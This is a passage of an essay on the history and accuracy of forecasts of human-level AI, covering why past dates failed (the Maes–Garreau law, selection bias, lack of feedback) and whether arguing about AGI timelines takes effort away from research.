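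Despite these misses, company leaders were not the worst forecasters in Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, AI experts expected too little progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to 18. He includes himself among those who were too cautious.

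Todd's rule fits predictions about the next year or so better than predictions of human-level AI. He examined a period of unusually fast progress, in which the boldest forecasters were bound to look good. Tripling the time Musk allowed for an AI smarter than any person gives a date of around 2029, and nobody yet knows whether that is right.

*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away. The scorecard also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which Kurzweil never did for his "essentially correct" predictions.

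*AI 2027* notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those predictions are open until 2030. Anthropic has also predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions by which to check progress. The post restates the prediction precisely enough to be proved wrong, and concludes that it probably won't come true.

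## Why so many dates were wrong

By 2012, enough predicted dates had passed for researchers to look for a pattern in the errors. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Armstrong and Sotala counted any statement that narrows down what might happen in the future as a prediction, including arguments that AI is impossible. Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

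Armstrong and Sotala concluded from those 95 predictions that experts seem to be no better than amateurs at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and that recent predictions look much like the ones that had already failed.

### How 95 predictions became 95 years

The predictors had expressed themselves in different ways, so Armstrong converted each statement into a single year.

| What the predictor gave | What Armstrong recorded |
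|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50% chance | That year |
| The answers of several experts | The median expert's year |
| Only a date for a weaker AI or a superintelligence | That date, without adjustment |

Taking midpoints turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, a year he never singled out, and Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 into 2012, although he thought 2008 to 2010 most likely. A phrase such as "within thirty years" can mean either a range or a deadline, and Armstrong read extracts from the originals to decide which. AI Impacts points out that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but Armstrong's method could date their predictions fifty years apart.

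Armstrong says in *AI timeline prediction data* that the collection includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as non-expert.

### Experts, amateurs and the twenty-year wait

Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Gaps of 50 years between the experts' predictions were common. If two forecasts are 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so many of these experts will be badly wrong whatever happens. The group as a whole could still do well, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* makes this point in defence of collecting such forecasts.

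Experts and non-experts both favoured a date for AI 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and most were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s.

The similarity between experts and amateurs is weaker evidence than it looks. With groups of 62 and 33, a real difference of fifteen percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The labels may also hide differences. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions made since 2000 into four groups, the median date was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for people who were neither futurists nor AI researchers. Those two groups had only six people each, but combining them would produce dates in between, which might look much like the experts' dates.

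The similarity to the failed predictions is more worrying. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 1965 meant 1985, and one who said it in 2005 meant 2025, so they can't both have been right. If people give the same wait whenever they are asked, their answers contain little information about the date. AI Impacts found that the wait barely changed over time (the correlation between the year of a prediction and its wait was 0.13). But people made most of these predictions within twenty years of one another, so this is not strong evidence of a sixty-year habit.

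Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range, but it doesn't show their motives. A cynical explanation is that a twenty-year wait makes a researcher's work sound important without any risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Three of Good's four predictions fall within the range, as does Simon's of 1960, and both men lived to see their dates pass. Twenty years is also a natural round number to choose for anyone who can't see how to build the machine in ten.

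### The Maes–Garreau law

Another explanation is that forecasters hope AI will save them from dying. The writer Kevin Kelly stated this suspicion as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* in 2007. Under the law, most favourable predictions about future technology are for dates no later than the "point", which is the latest date the forecaster could live to see.

Kelly named the law after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Some of Maes's colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and live forever. For a 1993 talk in Austria, she gathered public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. Brooks, who worked with her, wrote that the years matched for every predictor. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

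Kelly therefore made his own list of Singularity predictions, with help from a researcher. In half the cases, the Singularity would arrive before the predictor died, assuming everyone lived to 100. This is a much weaker result than a match at the age of seventy, because a forty-year-old could name any year in the next sixty and fit the law. Half also falls short of the "most" in the law.

The list is also badly sourced. Kelly gave no references for his dates, and several of them misrepresent the person:

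- Bostrom appears with 2004, the start of his range for computing power rather than a date for the Singularity.
- Minsky appears with 2070, although he had joked that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years.
- Yudkowsky appears with 2005, the target he would have liked to meet.

Turing and Good are missing altogether.

Kelly pointed out that people expected several other great changes around 2040, about when the last baby boomers would be dying. These included China's economy overtaking America's and the world's population peaking. He took this as support for the law, but people don't expect a population peak to save them from death. The shared date suggests instead that people tend to expect large changes in a few decades, whatever they hope for.

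Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, nine or ten would have fallen that close by chance.

AI Impacts tested the law differently, by comparing the predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about eighty, thirty-year-olds would predict a wait of fifty years and seventy-year-olds a wait of ten, so the correlation would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. The two tests use versions of the same collection of predictions, so they aren't independent, but neither supports the law.

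The law might still hold for other events. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that copying a mind into a computer could save its owner from death, whereas human-level AI alone would not. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, hopes to live to see the Singularity, which he predicts for 2045, when he will be 97. He fits Kelly's loose version, but one example can't establish a law, and he calculated the date from computing prices.

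Wishful thinking can't explain the most recent early dates. *AI 2027* predicts superhuman AI within a few years and urges companies to slow down, so its prediction is hardly wishful.

### A small circle of predictors

AI Impacts later cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also removed some entries that the collectors had gathered in a biased way. For example, one group had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded only the "within 70 years" answers as predictions, so the date depended mainly on the question. The median of Armstrong's single years stayed at 2030 after these cuts, but AI Impacts did not repeat his comparison of experts and amateurs.

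A more serious limitation is that most of the predictors belonged to a few groups. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from just three:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists
- 18 from futurists of the 1990s who met on mailing lists such as the Extropians' or corresponded with people who did
- 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012

He gives 29 for everyone else, which can't be right, because the four numbers would then add up to 75 instead of 65. The other three groups total 46, or 71% of 65, so "29" is probably a slip for 19. The error remains in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, the current version of his report. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 27 interviewees in the collection instead of 23, perhaps because Muehlhauser put some of them in other groups.

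The searchers had close links to two of the three groups. Yudkowsky was a regular on the Extropians' list, and his institute paid for the search and created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thinks people from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts, and he found several himself that the collection lacked. Experts and amateurs may therefore have given similar dates partly because many of them had been reading and debating one another.

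### Why every failed date was too early

Until human-level AI arrives, every predicted date that passes is too early, and no prediction can be shown to be too late. Critics point out that all the failed dates were too early, but that would be true of any group of forecasters, however good.

Suppose that in 2000 ten people predicted human-level AI for 2006, 2011, 2015, 2020, 2025, 2031, 2036, 2042, 2050 and 2065. By the end of 2026, five of those dates have passed, and all were too early. The table shows how the ten predictions would score if human-level AI arrived in three different years.

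| Year the machine arrives | Failed by the end of 2026 | Too early in the end | Too late in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2040 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2080 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If the Singularity arrives in 2028, the group's median will have been exactly right, but if it arrives in 2080, all ten predictions will have been much too early. In every row, the same five predictions have failed by the end of 2026, so those failures can't be used to tell which case is the real one.

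The share of predictions whose dates have passed is more informative. If nine in ten of the dates had passed, the predictions as a group would clearly have been too early. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012. In AI Impacts' version, about half of the predictions are for 2037 or later, so they are still open in December 2026. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, more of the predictions in that version would be too late than too early.

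A failed date does count against an open one if both came from the same faulty reasoning.

### Too little feedback

Psychologists have studied which tasks experts do well, and Armstrong and Sotala apply the findings to predictions about AI. Experts do best when similar problems come up repeatedly, when they can break a problem into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather learns this within a day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades and will probably make only a few such predictions in a lifetime. The only feature of the task that Armstrong and Sotala found clearly favourable was that people expect and allow for errors.

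I. J. Good, for example, made four predictions between 1959 and 1970, and none of the predicted dates had arrived when he made the last. He could see that progress had been slow, but he couldn't learn how far off his guesses usually were. Even when forecasters get feedback, they may not accept it. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and gave himself about twice the score that Armstrong's volunteers did.

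Interim predictions like those in *AI 2027* are the best remedy available, since they gave its forecasters feedback within a year.

A lack of feedback explains why forecasters made such large errors and kept making them, but not why any of their dates were too early, since forecasters who predict too late a date get no correction either.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend relying on explicit models more than on an expert's unaided judgement. In other fields, even simple models built from experts' own criteria often beat the experts. An explicit model makes assumptions easier to find, but they still need testing. Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doubling times was an explicit model, and applying it literally gave a precise but badly wrong date.

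### Faster computers without the programs

Armstrong and Sotala call predictions like Moravec's "Moore's law hence AI". This reasoning explains much of why Moravec's 1970s predictions, Vinge's prediction of thirty years and Yudkowsky's calculation for 2021 were wrong. It explains little of Simon's or Minsky's errors, since they thought the computers of their day were already nearly good enough.

People extrapolated curves in this way before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. He noticed that coal production kept doubling, inferred that all technology was accelerating, and later extended the law to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction failed, and the mistake is easy to see, because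 more coal doesn't by itself produce more thought.

The inference from computing power to intelligence is much better than that, but it still needs an argument. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone differently. Moore's law did well on this test, since it seemed to require little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. But the test concerns only the chips. A forecaster also has to show that fast enough chips will lead to intelligent programs without any new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters had left this step out.

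The forecasters who based their dates on computing power were right that AI needed it, but they treated it as enough on its own. The method can also produce dates that are too late if the forecaster overestimates how much computing power AI needs, as Cotra probably did.

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society depend more on people's assumptions about history and technological change than on their technical knowledge. If that also applies to dates, it would help explain why AI experts did no better than amateurs, since someone can know how to train a neural network without knowing how long an exponential trend will last.

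### Discoveries that nobody could schedule

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", meaning progress that comes from enough work and money, and "insight", meaning progress that needs a new idea. People can estimate how long grind will take fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating when a new idea will arrive.

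Turing treated the whole problem as grind. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write the program for his test, provided they threw nothing away. The arithmetic works out:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which is close to the storage capacity he thought the computer would need. But sixty people could not have started, because nobody knew what to write. The same cause explains most of the founders' errors, since they too were counting on discoveries that nobody had made.

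Vinge was unusually open about ignoring this problem. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". One could hold that view when predicting whether the Singularity will happen, since there may be many routes to it, but it is much harder to defend when predicting the date.

Yudkowsky's forecasts of 2001 are a special case. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that people estimate the length of a project quite well unless they are directly involved. Yudkowsky was directly involved, and he had moved his date forward mainly because of his own design. He treated this untested design as the missing insight and assumed that only the grind was left.

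Armstrong and Sotala used solving the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an unpredictable insight. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. If the proof claimed in November 2026 holds up, it will illustrate their point and show that an unpredictable discovery can come sooner than people expect.

How much this cause affects predictions whose dates have not yet passed depends on what AI still lacks. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from steady work on known ideas, which has made short-range forecasting easier. If learning on the job needs a new idea, as half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll seem to think AGI in general does, forecasters who extend current trends will repeat Turing's mistake.

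### Changing definitions

A prediction can also seem wrong because people have changed their minds about what counts as intelligence. After Deep Blue won, hardly anyone still thought that great chess required general intelligence. Simon's chess prediction came true later than he said it would, but a reader who faults it because the machine wasn't intelligent is judging it by a different standard.

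Definitions explain some of the disputes over Kurzweil's grades, and perhaps part of the gap between the survey dates for tasks and for occupations. But the clearest failures, the predictions of an ultraintelligent machine by 1978 and a Singularity by 2006, were wrong under any reasonable definition. Vagueness can also make a forecast look too late, as with the 2009 survey's date for the Turing test.

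Armstrong himself blurred definitions slightly by treating dates for superintelligence as dates for human-level AI. Few of the predictions were for superintelligence, and about as many were for something less than human-level AI, so the errors probably balanced out across the collection, though they still matter for anyone who looks up a single predictor.

### The boldest dates are the best known

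People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so than people who expect it later. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares this with homeopathy, where "homeopathy works" gets more search results than "homeopathy doesn't work", although most people probably don't believe it works. People have less reason to publish a view that most others already hold. Publishers also prefer alarming books, and a machine that may arrive in ten years is more alarming than one that may take a century.

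Some of the selection happens without anyone choosing to be bold. Suppose ten people each write a book about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will have no reason to. Someone collecting predictions from these books would find only dates before 2050, even though the median of all ten authors' expectations could be 2050.

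Collectors can make the same mistake with a bet. The 2012 collection includes Kurzweil's side of the Turing test bet but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts used the gap between surveys and public statements to estimate that these effects make the median public prediction less than a decade too early. The estimate is rough, but effects of that size are too small to explain errors of forty or fifty years.

The choice of career may matter more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on general AI. This could explain the whole gap of nearly two decades between the two groups' dates. But the same gap would appear if the researchers working on general AI knew more, and the data fit both explanations.

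The field's reputation owes much to selection, because people are most likely to repeat an expert's prediction when it was spectacularly wrong. Few people quote the cautious computer scientists polled in 1972, but many remember Moravec for predicting 2010, a date he gave only for a supercomputer. A study of famous predictions will therefore overstate the field's overconfidence.

Selection explains why later readers know much more about Simon's prediction than about Shannon's doubts, but it doesn't explain why the prediction was wrong. Simon expected discoveries that nobody made in time.

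### Dates that were too late

Some forecasts about narrower achievements have already proved wrong because they gave dates that were too late, including Brooks's on driverless taxis and several survey answers about writing and programming. A lack of feedback helps to explain these errors. Survey respondents rarely hear how their previous answers turned out, so someone who underestimates progress in one survey can easily do the same in the next. Publication bias doesn't explain these late forecasts, because it favours early dates.

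Unexpected discoveries can also make a predicted date too early or too late. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in 2016 couldn't have known how much a large network would learn from predicting the next word. The survey dates moved much earlier only after researchers had seen this in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Open Philanthropy's review of AI forecasts on Metaculus supports this explanation. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of relevant papers. They expected the field to receive more resources than it did and to make less progress with them.

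Earlier failed predictions may have contributed to later ones. A forecaster who knows that every past date was too early may add a few decades to her own as a precaution. But the failed dates are not a fair sample of all predictions, because until the machine arrives, only dates that were too early can be proved wrong.

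## Does arguing about the date take effort from research?

People keep predicting when general AI will arrive, although nearly all the predicted dates that have passed were wrong. Some critics think this does harm, because people who argue about the date could be doing useful research instead. Whether the critics are right depends partly on why people make these predictions.

### Motives that people admit to

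The most practical motive is planning, which is also why Good wanted his 1959 guess. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI when he wrote *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) for a forum of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He explains that someone who expects AGI soon may do best to use the influence she already has, while someone who expects it much later can spend years learning new skills. The date may also affect which safety research is useful and whether a policy that takes decades to work is worth starting.

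A second reason people predict dates is to persuade others. Brundage thought the early surveys and reports were partly meant to collect credible evidence that AGI was not a crazy thing to talk about. One reader replied that acquaintances who had shrugged off descriptions of the technical danger became much more concerned after learning about Cotra's biological anchors. Dates can also help raise money. Yudkowsky named the yearly budget he needed to meet his 2005 target, which gave donors an idea of what their money would pay for.

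Some people want to know whether they will live to see the Singularity. Kurzweil is open about this, and the computer scientist Aaronson (2008) writes in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil takes hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances. Others ask out of fear, and another reply to Brundage points out that some want to know whether AGI threatens future generations or their own lives. These two groups hope for opposite answers, so a personal interest in the date doesn't always lead people to prefer an early one.

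Dates also help people test their ideas about AI. Brundage says he first got involved in the field partly because it puzzled him that people's dates differed so widely. The *AI 2027* forecasters learned from grading their predictions that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers. They could not have learned this from a claim that AI would transform research "eventually".

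People clearly enjoy discussing the date, though hardly anyone gives sociability as a reason for doing so. The Extropians grouped themselves by the date they projected. In the summer of 2022, after several impressive language and image models came out, Brundage wrote that the question had prompted "countless in-person conversations" within a few months.

### Motives that critics suspect

Critics tend to suggest less flattering reasons for predicting a date. Some point to self-importance, or to the fear of death behind the Maes–Garreau law. Others say people enjoy guessing the year because it feels like a game with a right answer.

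Company employees face a different suspicion. When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that people often dismiss warnings of rapid progress as hype if they come from the industry. He gave this as one reason he looked forward to being independent.

These suspicions may be right about some people, but they are hard to check, and they don't show that a date is wrong. An executive who wants investors to expect AGI by 2029 may also have good evidence for that date.

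### What the complaint has to show

The complaint that dates take effort away from research needs three premises:

1. People spend a substantial amount of effort on dates.
2. They would otherwise spend much of that effort on research.
3. The dates don't improve anyone's decisions.

The complaint that arguing about the date takes effort from research fails if the arguing takes little effort, because the loss is then too small to matter. It also fails if the people arguing would otherwise only argue about something else. It doesn't require dates to be useless for making decisions. Dates could improve decisions a little, and the complaint would still succeed if the lost research would have been worth more.

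Critics also disagree about what the forecasters should be doing instead, whether that is building AI, making it safe, regulating it, or solving easier scientific problems first.

### Yudkowsky on Kurzweil

An early version of the complaint appeared on the SL4 mailing list in June 2002. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had defended Kurzweil for helping people understand the Singularity, and thought Kurzweil probably hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, writing that Kurzweil was devoted entirely to predicting the Singularity and met any suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

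Yudkowsky thought this was because Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that the Singularity was inevitable. If Kurzweil admitted that someone's work could make it come sooner or turn out better, he would also have to admit that without this work it might come late or go badly. Yudkowsky therefore questioned whether Kurzweil deserved praise for altruism before he had either urged students to enter relevant professions or paid for some research on modelling the brain.

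He conceded that Kurzweil probably did more good than harm, though by accident, because some of Kurzweil's readers would search for "Singularity" and find Yudkowsky's institute.

Yudkowsky objected that Kurzweil, who was famous and wealthy, did nothing beyond predicting. He wasn't really complaining about wasted time, and he clearly didn't think that naming a date was wrong, since he had posted a forecast of his own only five months earlier. The message gives only Yudkowsky's side, and Kurzweil had spent much of his career building machines.

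Yudkowsky also claimed that defending the prediction had damaged Kurzweil's thinking. According to him, Kurzweil argued only for copying the brain because that was easy to defend on television, whereas it was harder to explain that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner. If Yudkowsky was right, arguing about the Singularity not only takes time but can also lead people to believe whatever is easiest to defend. Neither detailed copies of the brain nor a general theory of intelligence produced the AI systems of 2026.

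### Aaronson's easier questions

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, read *The Singularity Is Near* and explained why he wasn't going to spend his life worrying about the Singularity. His main reason was that researchers would probably have to answer much easier questions first, and they couldn't yet answer those. He compared human-level AI to P versus NP, the hardest open problem in his own field. Theorists can state that problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it, so most of them work on smaller problems that might lead to a solution.

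Aaronson thought that asking how long the original question would take to answer was equally unproductive. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but he wrote that even the greatest mathematicians who had tried earlier could say little of use about how far away the proof was.

He also appealed to comparative advantage. He saw nothing wrong with thinking about the Singularity, but a few capable people were already doing it, so everyone else had less need to. This is a sensible argument for limiting how many people debate the date, but not for stopping the debate altogether.

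Aaronson's advice to work on simpler problems has held up better than his own guess about the date. He wrote that, if forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises. That now looks far too long, even though human-level AI hasn't arrived. But companies made much of their progress by working on a simpler problem, predicting the next word in a text.

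Yudkowsky replied below the essay that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance for knowledge that the problem was hard. He wrote that before the first aeroplanes, powered flight looked fifty years away or impossible, even when it was five years away. If he was right, a feeling that AI is distant or near is poor evidence of when it will arrive, so the argument weakens the case for confident dates more than it strengthens the case for early ones.

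### Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year

By 2021 Yudkowsky had stopped naming years, which he called a "cognitively harmful" activity in his essay on biological anchors. He feared that he would reason worse if he turned his intuitions into probabilities and relied on them. He also found that thinking about AI timelines (how long AI will take to arrive) was bad for his mental health, and he worried that others would cope less well.

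He was therefore worried about the forecaster's judgement and peace of mind, not lost time. Anyone who has planned around a precise date and then watched it pass will see his point. But people who refuse to state a date still have to decide what to work on, and they will rely on a private sense of how long they have. Keeping it private mainly prevents others from checking it. Yudkowsky's own early forecasts were wrong, but readers know this only because he published them. At least one reader also thought it rude of him to criticize other people's clear forecasts without making any of his own.

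### Brundage's case, and why he changed his mind

Brundage made the most thorough case against spending more effort on dates. He didn't say that nobody should work on them, and he had done so himself. He argued that more work would achieve less than people expected, for six reasons:

- Surveys and reports had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility.
- People who still weren't convinced probably wouldn't be moved by slightly better evidence of the same kind.
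- Knowing roughly when a new ability will arrive often doesn't help people prepare for it.
- Most of the useful work is the same whether AGI is near or fairly distant.
- In about a decade of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident date would have helped much.
- Too much speculation might damage the reputation of effective altruists.

He called the last reason the weakest. The third is more persuasive because he had experienced it. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but being right didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system as it appeared, coordinate with other organizations, and explain the risks to people who had ignored the forecasts.

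In October 2024 Brundage wrote that he had changed his mind and now thought most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, someone has to show them why. His example was the many warnings about pandemics before COVID.

Brundage reversed only part of his position. He repeated that many of the right policies are fairly independent of the exact date, but he gave up his view that dates had already had most of their effect in persuading people. He asked for measurements of what AI systems can do, projections from those measurements, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve, rather than more debate about the year of AGI. He admitted that policymakers might still act slowly even if this work became very rigorous.

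### How much effort goes into dates

Nobody seems to have measured how much time or money people spend predicting AI. The only estimate is a rough guess in Brundage's 2022 post that the question had taken up at least dozens of "smart-person-years" and possibly hundreds or thousands. He said he didn't know how much people were investing, and the top of his range is about a hundred times the bottom.

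Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 AI researchers for its 2023 survey. If they spend half their time on research, they do about 10,000 person-years of it a year. Fifty person-years spent on dates would equal about two days of their combined research, and 2,000 would equal about ten weeks. Brundage's guess covers all the effort up to 2022, so even the higher figure is small compared with AI research as a whole.

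Surveys are also fairly cheap. Paying 2,778 respondents $50 each costs about $139,000. If each took an hour to answer, the survey took about a year and a half of one person's full-time work, plus the organizers' time.

The first premise is therefore probably false for AI research in general, but it may be true of smaller communities. Brundage was writing mainly for people working on AI safety. There were few of them until recently, so a few thousand person-years would be an enormous amount of their time. Dates may well have taken up a large share of the discussion on the mailing lists of the 1990s, but most members were not in a position to build an AI.

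Arguing about dates may do harm besides taking up researchers' time. Exaggerated promises in the 1960s made AI researchers reluctant to predict anything for years afterwards, and a failed prediction can make people doubt a field's other claims. Brundage's readers disagreed about whether forecasts were bad for a reputation. One thought well-argued forecasts would improve it by convincing people.

### What the forecasters would otherwise have done

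Arguing about the date takes time from research only if the forecaster would otherwise have done research. Clemmensen and Kelly, for example, were not AI researchers. If they had never thought about the Singularity, general AI would probably not have arrived any sooner.

Many researchers have both predicted dates and done research. Turing's prediction for 2000 takes up a few lines of a paper that also proposed his test and sketched how a machine might learn. Moravec built robots while he worked on his curves. Shane Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and by 2011 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, and he argued in 2006 that people could reach the Singularity within ten years if they really tried. He also helped run the AGI-09 survey.

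These examples show that people can predict a date and still build things. The predictions may still have taken effort from their research. Moravec, for example, might have built better robots if he had written fewer books. The examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the predictions of researchers who were successful at something else.

The second premise is more plausible for professional forecasters. People like Cotra and Kokotajlo could have worked full-time on AI safety or policy, and Brundage listed tasks they could have done, such as assessing the risks of new systems, helping AI companies coordinate, and getting capable people into government. But predicted dates make up for some of this lost effort by attracting people to the field, as they attracted Brundage. One of his readers pointed out, though, that anyone persuaded to work on AI safety has to give up other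 work that may also be valuable.

Another reader suggested that research on timelines could also bring general AI sooner, by encouraging people to work on a technology they now expect to see in their lifetimes. People who want general AI as soon as possible would welcome this, but those who think it is dangerous would consider it the worst effect of publishing dates. Nobody has shown how large the effect is.

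In the same discussion, a researcher who had worked on machine learning since the late 1980s recalled that he and his colleagues had vaguely expected AGI by about 2020. In 2022, he thought it still seemed 15 to 30 years away. He worried that talk of AGI distracted people from what narrower systems could do sooner, such as swarms of drones that assassinate heads of state, or fake videos so good that soldiers can't trust their orders. He wanted people to forecast those dangers instead.

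### Whether dates change decisions

Brundage argued that most of the useful work doesn't depend on the date, unless the possible dates are as far apart as one year and a hundred years away. Several of his readers disagreed and gave specific examples.

One of them, who worked on AI safety, said that with five years left he would take the most promising existing methods, despite their flaws, and try to make them work on larger systems. With ten years he would look for new ideas, and with twenty he would spend more time training other researchers. He cared more about the ratio between two timelines than the number of years between them, so the difference between 5 and 10 years mattered much more to him than the difference between 20 and 25. He guessed that a quarter to a half of safety researchers would find better timeline estimates similarly useful.

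Another reader said that about once a week, a conversation about careers depended on timelines. Technical research can produce useful results early in a career, but gaining influence in government may take many years, so an early date makes government a worse choice.

Carl Shulman pointed out that the stakes are higher for large funders. When a project helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the project's expected value and justifies spending twice as much for the same result. A leading AI laboratory could absorb billions of dollars a year, so a funder who got the probability wrong could waste a lot of money. Brundage replied that such a project might make sense even if AGI took longer, but that if he rewrote the post he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample.

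A simple example shows how much precision a planner needs. Suppose that a researcher has to choose between a three-year project worth 1 and a twelve-year project worth 3, and that each is worthless if AI arrives before she finishes. She thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will take longer than three years, so the short project has an expected value of 0.9. If p is the chance that AI will take longer than twelve years, the long project has an expected value of 3p. The long project is better if

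3p > 0.9, or p > 30%.

She doesn't need an exact year to answer this. To see which dates would change her mind, suppose that after the first three years, AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Each median, counted from the end of 2026, then gives a value for p.

| Median date for AI | Chance that AI takes longer than 12 years | Value of the 3-year project | Value of the 12-year project |
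|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | 15% | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| End of 2034 | 31% | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| End of 2040 | 56% | 0.9 | 1.67 |
| End of 2050 | 70% | 0.9 | 2.10 |

If she is confident that the median is 2040 or later, she should choose the long project, and arguing about 2040 versus 2050 wastes her time. If she can't decide between 2032 and 2040, a better forecast could change her choice. If the median is around 2034, the two projects are worth nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one would make very little difference.

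A median alone can also mislead her. Suppose a colleague gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within three years, a 20% chance in the nine years after that, and a 20% chance of taking longer. The long project is worth more to him (3 × 0.2 = 0.6) than the short one (0.4), even though his median is less than three years away. Both projects fail if AI arrives within three years, so that possibility gives him no reason to prefer either. The long project is better whenever AI, if it takes longer than three years, has more than a one-third chance of taking longer than twelve.

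The same example shows when a forecast is worth paying for. Suppose the first researcher believes that a careful study would tell her p is either 20% or 60%, with equal chances. Without the study she would use the average, 40%, and choose the long project, which is then worth 1.2. With it she would choose the short project in the first case and the long one in the second, for an average of

(0.9 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.35.

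The study is therefore worth 0.15 to her, an eighth of the value of her original plan. If the possible answers were 40% and 60%, she would choose the long project either way, so the study would be worth nothing.

If a hundred researchers face the same choice, one published study is worth 15 to them altogether, and carrying out a separate study for each of them would be wasteful. This supports the view of another of Brundage's readers that institutions specializing in forecasting are most likely to produce good dates, and that most other people's time is too valuable to spend on them.

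Real projects usually have some value even if they are left unfinished, and the value of finished work can depend on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably does the most good if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years. People doing this work matter most towards the early end of that range, and money matters most towards the late end. Work to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided probably does the most good if full automation is more than ten years away. These conclusions, like the example, use broad ranges of years.

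The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Rough forecasts can change careers, research plans and large donations, although a more exact year usually adds little. Brundage had asked for several historical cases in which people sensibly changed their plans because of work on dates, and could not have justified the change just from the evidence that AGI was possible this century. His readers gave reasons why a date should matter to them, but they gave few documented cases in which a plan turned out better because of a date.

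### Whether to fund more forecasting

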